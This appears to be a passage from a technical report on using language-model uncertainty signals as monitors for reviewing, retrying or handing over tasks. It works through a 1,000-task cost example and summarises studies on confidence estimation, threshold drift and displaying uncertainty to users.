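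After these ten rounds, the scores ranked failures within a task only slightly better than chance. The best score had an AUROC of 0.61 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.66), and disagreement between the two models had an AUROC of 0.55. Each score is calculated before the robot moves and is the same for all three attempts from one starting position, so it can distinguish between starting positions but not between attempts from the same position.

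The repeated attempts show how much such a score could predict at best. Before the extra training, differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 76% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between starting positions for only 3% to 7%. After the training, tasks accounted for 27% to 37% and starting positions for 20% to 25%. The remaining variation, about 44%, was between attempts at the same task from the same position, which no score calculated from the starting scene can predict.

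## Using uncertainty as a monitor

A monitor is a rule for deciding, based on an uncertainty signal, whether to accept an answer, check it, try again or hand the task to a person. Knowing how hard each task is for the model is enough for some of these decisions, but not for judging a single answer to a task of intermediate difficulty.

### A monitor that knows every pass rate

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks once each. Its pass rate is 0.05 on 300 of them, 0.5 on 400 and 0.95 on 300. On average it fails 285, 200 and 15 tasks in the three groups, or 500 in total. A monitor flags tasks for a person to review. It has access to each task's exact pass rate but no information about the attempt.

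In the table below, precision is the share of flagged tasks that the model failed. The first two rows show what the monitor catches. In the last two rows, the model's uncertainty is as low on 100 of the hardest tasks as on the easiest ones, as it would be if the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

| Flagged groups | Tasks flagged | Failures caught | Precision | Failure rate of accepted answers |
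|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 300 | 285 | 95% | 31% |
| Hardest and middle | 700 | 485 | 69% | 5% |
| Hardest, 100 tasks disguised | 200 | 190 | 95% | 39% |
| Hardest and middle, 100 disguised | 600 | 390 | 65% | 28% |

Flagging only the hardest group sends few correct answers to review but leaves 215 failures among the 700 accepted answers. Flagging the middle group as well catches 200 more failures but requires 400 more reviews, half of them of correct answers. The monitor's pooled AUROC is 0.88, the highest value possible using difficulty alone.

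How much to flag depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a missed failure. If a review costs $10 and always catches a failure, and a missed failure costs $50, a review is worth its cost whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. Reviewing the two harder groups then costs $7,750, including missed failures, compared with $13,750 for reviewing only the hardest group and $10,000 for reviewing everything. If a missed failure costs only $15, the break-even point rises to 67% and only the hardest group is worth reviewing.

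A signal that distinguishes failed from successful attempts at the same task would reduce the number of reviews needed in the middle group, but only an accurate signal would reduce it much. A warning that appears on 60% of failures and 40% of successes has a within-task AUROC of 0.6, about what token certainty achieved in mathematics and science. Reviewing the 200 middle-group answers that had this warning would find 120 failures, compared with 100 from reviewing 200 of the group's answers at random. If the warning still appeared on 60% of failures but only 5% of successes, finding the same 120 failures would take 130 reviews.

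Disguised failures hurt the monitor's performance more. With both harder groups flagged, the failure rate of accepted answers rises from 5% to 28%, and pooled AUROC falls to 0.75. When the monitor flags only the hardest group, precision stays at 95%, so a team that looked only at flagged tasks would not notice the problem. Checking a random sample of accepted answers would reveal it quickly, because with both harder groups flagged, 50 answers would contain about 14 failures instead of two or three.

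### Estimating accuracy over a stream of work

The same monitor is much better at estimating how many tasks the model solves than at finding the failures. It predicts 500 successes, and the actual number will usually be within 22 of that, an error of about two percentage points. The monitor can't identify which of the middle attempts succeeded, but its errors on them largely cancel out in the total. The disguised tasks bias the total upward. With 100 of them, the monitor predicts 590 successes when the true average is still 500.

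Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (*Entropy Sentinel*, 2026) tested this use on nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten mathematics and science benchmarks. They computed the entropy at each token position in a response, using the 20 most probable tokens, and summarised the values with ten statistics, including the mean, the maximum and several percentiles. A classifier trained on labelled responses used these statistics to estimate the probability that the answer was right. They then averaged these probabilities over each benchmark to estimate the model's accuracy on it.

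Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested the classifier on benchmarks whose labels they had not used to train it. When they trained it on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, its average error in estimating accuracy on the other eight benchmarks ranged from 0.03 for Phi-3.5-Mini to 0.15 for GPT-OSS-20B. An error of 0.15 could mean estimating 65% when the true accuracy is 50%. The rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90 for every model except Qwen3-8B, for which it was 0.76.

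The choice of training data mattered more than the type of classifier. Training on GSM8K, which is easy, and OlympiadBench, which is hard, gave lower errors for all nine models than training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty. The worst pair was two hard benchmarks, on which the models averaged 14% accuracy, so the classifier had few correct answers to learn from and little basis for predicting success on easier questions. The median error for that pair was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for GSM8K and OlympiadBench.

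This result concerns the benchmarks used for training. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro don't report average errors by the accuracy of the test benchmark, so it's unclear whether very easy and very hard benchmarks are also estimated best. The opposite may be true, because a classifier with a weak signal gives estimates close to the average of its training data. If it always estimated 50%, it would be off by 5 points on a benchmark with 55% accuracy and by 40 points on one with 10%.

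One simpler measure did nearly as well as the full method. It adds up the improbability of every token in a response and rescales the total to a probability. Its median error across the nine models was 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the full method. Averaging the improbability over tokens instead of adding it up raised the error to 0.21. The total grows with the length of the response, so part of its success may come from models writing more on harder problems. Comparing it with a baseline that uses only length would show how much.

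Some models' estimates were consistently off even when the ranking was good. For GPT-OSS-20B, training on nine benchmarks and testing on the tenth gave a rank correlation of 0.96 but a median error of 0.20. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro therefore recommend testing the method on the model in question, then using it mainly to decide which kinds of work to inspect first. They also note that even asking for shorter solutions can shift entropy without changing the model's ability.

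A few true labels can correct a constant error in the monitor's predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines predictions for all outputs with a small labelled sample. The correction is the average difference between outcome and prediction in that sample. In the example with disguised tasks, the monitor would predict about 59 successes in 100 randomly chosen tasks, a person would find about 50, and the estimated success rate for the whole stream would drop by nine percentage points.

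Adding the monitor's predictions to the labels also makes the estimate of accuracy more precise, though not by much if the monitor is poor. On a long stream with this mix of tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 labels alone. Adding predictions from the monitor that knows every pass rate lowers it to 3.6 points, but with the disguised tasks it falls only to 4.5.

### Choosing which tasks to retry or hand over

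Retrying helps most on intermediate tasks. Suppose a test can recognise a correct result, and the model gets one more attempt at each of the 500 tasks it failed. On average, it will solve 14 of the 285 failures in the hardest group, 100 of the 200 in the middle group and 14 of the 15 in the easiest. The sensible policy is to hand the hardest tasks to a person and retry the others. This policy requires a signal that distinguishes a pass rate of 0.5 from one of 0.05, which is harder than distinguishing 0.95 from 0.05.

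Yang and colleagues argue that confidence for such decisions should match a task's pass rate instead of the outcome of one response. They tested this by predicting the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a task with pass rate p. A task with p = 0.5 would look hopeless after one failed response, although 64 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

On MATH-500, a trained probe on Qwen3-8B predicted success within 64 attempts with a mean squared error of 0.013. Checking whether one response was right and using that result as the pass rate gave an error of 0.154. A rough estimate of the pass rate was therefore more useful than knowing one outcome for certain. For predicting success in one attempt, the errors were similar, at 0.047 for the probe and 0.054 for the single response.

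Yang and colleagues also used confidence to divide a fixed number of attempts among the problems, giving each attempt to the problem where it would add most to the expected number solved. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, this solved more problems than giving every problem the same number of attempts, whether the confidence came from a probe or was stated by the model. Running the probe takes less compute than generating one token. Measuring agreement between several full responses takes more compute than answering the question, so it is unsuitable if the aim is to save attempts.

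The quality of these estimates varied widely. On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.41 against the measured pass rates, worse than the 0.28 expected from random numbers between 0 and 1. The probe scored 0.06. Random numbers are a weak baseline, though. On GPQA, the probe beat them with a score of 0.16, but predicting Qwen3-8B's average pass rate for every question would have scored at most 0.13, a bound calculated from the random numbers' expected score.

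A model can be trained to estimate separately how likely it is to solve a problem and how likely a particular answer is to be right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. They rewarded the first estimate for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was right. For a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best single-estimate method.

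In principle, an early estimate trained on single outcomes should converge to the same value as one trained on group averages, because the outcomes average out to the pass rate. Group averages are less noisy. The late estimate is the one that could help judge individual answers, but the AUROCs that Finlay and colleagues report combine different questions, so they don't show whether it does.

An agent can also use confidence to decide whether to look something up before answering. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) rescales a model's stated confidence, reducing calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Low calibration error alone doesn't show that the agent can pick the right questions to look up.

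Zhou and colleagues found that certainty early in a response reflects difficulty, while certainty near the end better predicts whether that response is right. Based on this, their allocation method generates responses to a question until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until there are 256 responses. It then chooses an answer by weighted vote across all the responses, giving more weight to those that rank higher in certainty over their last 500 tokens.

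| Method | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 responses, plain vote | 78.71% | 100% |
| 256 responses, weighted vote | 79.71% | 100% |
| Early allocation, plain vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early allocation, weighted vote | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The full method raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% with 82.4% fewer tokens. The early signal accounts for the saving. The gain in accuracy comes from the late signal, since allocation with a plain vote was slightly less accurate than the full 256 responses. This gain varied by model, as weighting the votes after early allocation added 2.6 points for Gemma 4-E4B and nothing for Gemma 4-26B.

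Any rule that stopped sooner would achieve much of the saving. Across all models, questions received about 54 responses on average, and the median was 32 for every model. A fair test of the certainty signal would therefore compare the method with spreading the same number of tokens evenly over the questions, not with generating 256 responses to each. The rule also gives the most responses to questions with low certainty, including some that the model almost never solves. Extra votes seldom help on those questions, and the money would be better spent on a person or a stronger model.

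### Accepting or rejecting one answer

Evidence for using uncertainty to judge a single answer to a task of intermediate difficulty is weak outside a few settings, such as web search agents that can check what they have found. Zhou and colleagues compared token certainty across different segments of the response. The final answer was the best segment, but token certainty there gave an average within-task AUROC of only 0.633.

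Even when a measure of certainty ranks right responses above wrong ones, using it to choose an answer can fail. In an example from the same study, four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a certainty of 1, and the fifth gives the right answer with a certainty of 2. The ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer wins a vote weighted by certainty, 4 to 2. Picking the most certain response would give the right answer here. On real responses, though, picking the most certain one by another measure was 73.85% accurate, compared with 79.63% for a vote weighted by that measure.

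Checking the result directly is usually a better basis for accepting an answer than relying on the model's uncertainty. For code, this means running tests, and for a search question, it means comparing the answer with each clue. For a calculation, it can mean substituting the result back into the problem.

In the 1,000-task example, suppose a test catches 90% of failures in the middle group and wrongly rejects 5% of successes. The monitor sends the 300 hardest tasks to human reviewers and runs the test on the 400 middle ones. The test rejects 190 answers, which also go to the reviewers. They check 490 tasks, rather than the 700 they would check without the test, and find 465 of the 500 failures. The monitor accepts the other 510 answers, of which 7% are wrong. Without the test, it would accept only 300, of which 5% would be wrong.

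At $10 per review and $50 per missed failure, this saves $1,100 before the cost of the tests, so testing is worthwhile at up to $2.75 per task. Running an existing test may cost far less than that, but writing a reliable one for each new task may cost more. A test that caught only half of the failures would let 100 wrong answers through. Even if the test were free, this would cost more than sending the whole middle group to reviewers.

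Where no direct check exists, a second model can assess the answer with one more call, but it may share the first model's errors. Running the first model several times takes several times as much compute. Disagreement between its answers will identify many tasks of intermediate difficulty, but not which answer is right. For consequential work without a reliable test, the remaining option is human review, which takes about two reviews for every failure found.

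### When the model or the tasks change

A monitor tuned for one model can be badly wrong for its successor. Suppose a new model solves the 400 intermediate tasks 95% of the time and 200 of the 300 hardest tasks half the time, while the other 100 are as hard as before. Total failures fall from 500 to 230, and the intermediate tasks are now the 200 that used to be among the hardest.

If the monitor keeps using the old pass rates, flagging the hardest group catches 195 failures at 65% precision instead of 95%. Flagging the old middle group as well adds 400 reviews and catches 20 more failures. Reviewers would waste most of their time on tasks the new model handles well, and the 200 tasks that would now benefit from a retry would still go straight to a person.

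Using a threshold on the signal instead of a list of tasks avoids this only if a given value corresponds to the same chance of failure in both models. Zhou and colleagues had to choose the threshold for early certainty separately for each model. It ranged from 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B to 19.0 for Qwen3-8B, and was 16.5 for the larger Qwen3-32B. GPT-OSS-20B's average logit gap was below 17.5 for every type of token, so at Qwen3-8B's threshold of 19.0, few of its responses would qualify and nearly every question would run to the limit of 256.

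Post-training and reasoning can also make a model's remaining errors more confident or more uniform, so a better model may need a stricter threshold or a different signal. Even for one model, the best signal differed between coding benchmarks. *ARES* found that the number of uncertain tokens may need to be interpreted in opposite ways on easy and hard problems.

A change in the mix of tasks can push the failure rate among answers accepted by an uncertainty threshold above an acceptable limit, even if the model doesn't change. For example, if 90% of accepted answers are for easy tasks with a 5% failure rate and 10% are for middle tasks with a 50% failure rate, the overall failure rate is 9.5%, just within a limit of 10%. If the share of middle tasks doubles to 20%, the failure rate rises to 14%.

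*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a standard method that picks a threshold from labelled examples. The method guarantees, with high probability, that the error rate stays within a budget, provided new questions come from the same mix of groups as those examples. When the mix shifted moderately, the error rate for individual groups under a single threshold exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials.

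Their alternative sets separate thresholds for groups defined by subject and estimated difficulty, and declines to answer if no threshold is safe. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within the budget in all 500 trials, but answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer of the questions. Removing the division by difficulty brought violations back to 11%, the same as with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the models either answered nothing or, in Llama's case, still slightly exceeded the budget.

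According to *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), trained predictors of success also stop working when the questions change, because they learn which kinds of question are easy in the training data. Average token log probability held up better in that comparison, but it was among the weaker measures in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests, so its thresholds may still need adjusting for each new benchmark.

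Users of commercial models may have no control over when the model changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a provider's update can alter the quality of the answers and their calibration, so its results apply only to the versions tested. A team that relies on a threshold should recheck it after every update on newly labeled answers, including some that the monitor accepts.

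### Showing uncertainty to people

Many products could display the uncertainty and let the user decide. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers to difficult medical questions. The 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each saw eight answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, four right and four wrong. They could follow links or search the web before giving their own answer.

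One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it as a single score for the whole response, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each word.

| Display | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the model | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| Whole response | 61.7% | 65.7% | No significant change |
| Each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% |
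| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | No significant change |

None of the three uncertainty displays changed accuracy significantly, and average accuracy with each was lower than in the group that saw no uncertainty display. With 384 answers per group, the study could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. In every group, participants accepted roughly half of the model's wrong answers.

The displays did change behaviour, sometimes in unhelpful ways. Shading each word made participants more likely to agree with the model. Scores for each step made them less likely to click links or search the web, possibly because the breakdown seemed to give them enough information to judge the answer. Both the whole-response score and the step scores made participants less confident in their own answers without making them more accurate.

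Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard and that the uncertainty scores were often overconfident. They didn't select answers with good scores, because they wanted to reproduce what current methods provide, so the experiment can't show whether people would benefit from a more accurate signal. They also used a different method to compute uncertainty for each display, so the differences between groups may come from the scores as well as from how they were shown.

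### What to report about a monitor

An evaluation of a monitor should run each task several times and report results separately for extreme-success, intermediate and extreme-failure tasks, along with the cutoffs and the number of tasks in each band. It's best to use some of the attempts to assign tasks to bands and the rest to measure how well the signal predicts success. Otherwise, a task with a pass rate of 0.5 that happens to succeed four times out of four will fall in the extreme-success band and provide no failures to test the monitor on.

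Pooled AUROC should be reported with a difficulty baseline. In the 1,000-task example, pass rates alone give a pooled AUROC of 0.88, so a monitor that scores 0.85 does worse than this baseline. Pass rates are unavailable for new tasks in deployment, so a second baseline should use only what is known before the attempt, such as the subject, source and prompt length. A signal that can't beat this second baseline adds little to a simple rule about which kinds of task to check.

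Within-task AUROC measures how well the signal separates correct from incorrect answers to the same task. Evaluators should report it with a confidence interval for each difficulty band, the number of tasks that had both successes and failures, and how the average weights those tasks. For monitors of long agent tasks, they should also report when in the attempt they measured the signal, because a signal measured at the final step can't help stop a bad attempt early.

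AUROC doesn't say how much work a monitor lets through safely. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, therefore plot a model's accuracy on the tasks that remain as a predictor rejects more of them, and report the share it can accept while keeping errors below 5%, 10% or 20%. These are the shares for the 1,000-task example, if the monitor accepts the easiest group first and then adds middle tasks at random:

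| Highest acceptable error rate | Accepted using pass rates | Accepted if every outcome were known |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 53% |
| 10% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 45% | 63% |

The difference between the columns is the most that information about individual attempts could add. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include a version of the Brier score that is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always gives the model's average accuracy, so it would reveal a monitor that has learned only that average. The monitor given every pass rate would score 0.49.
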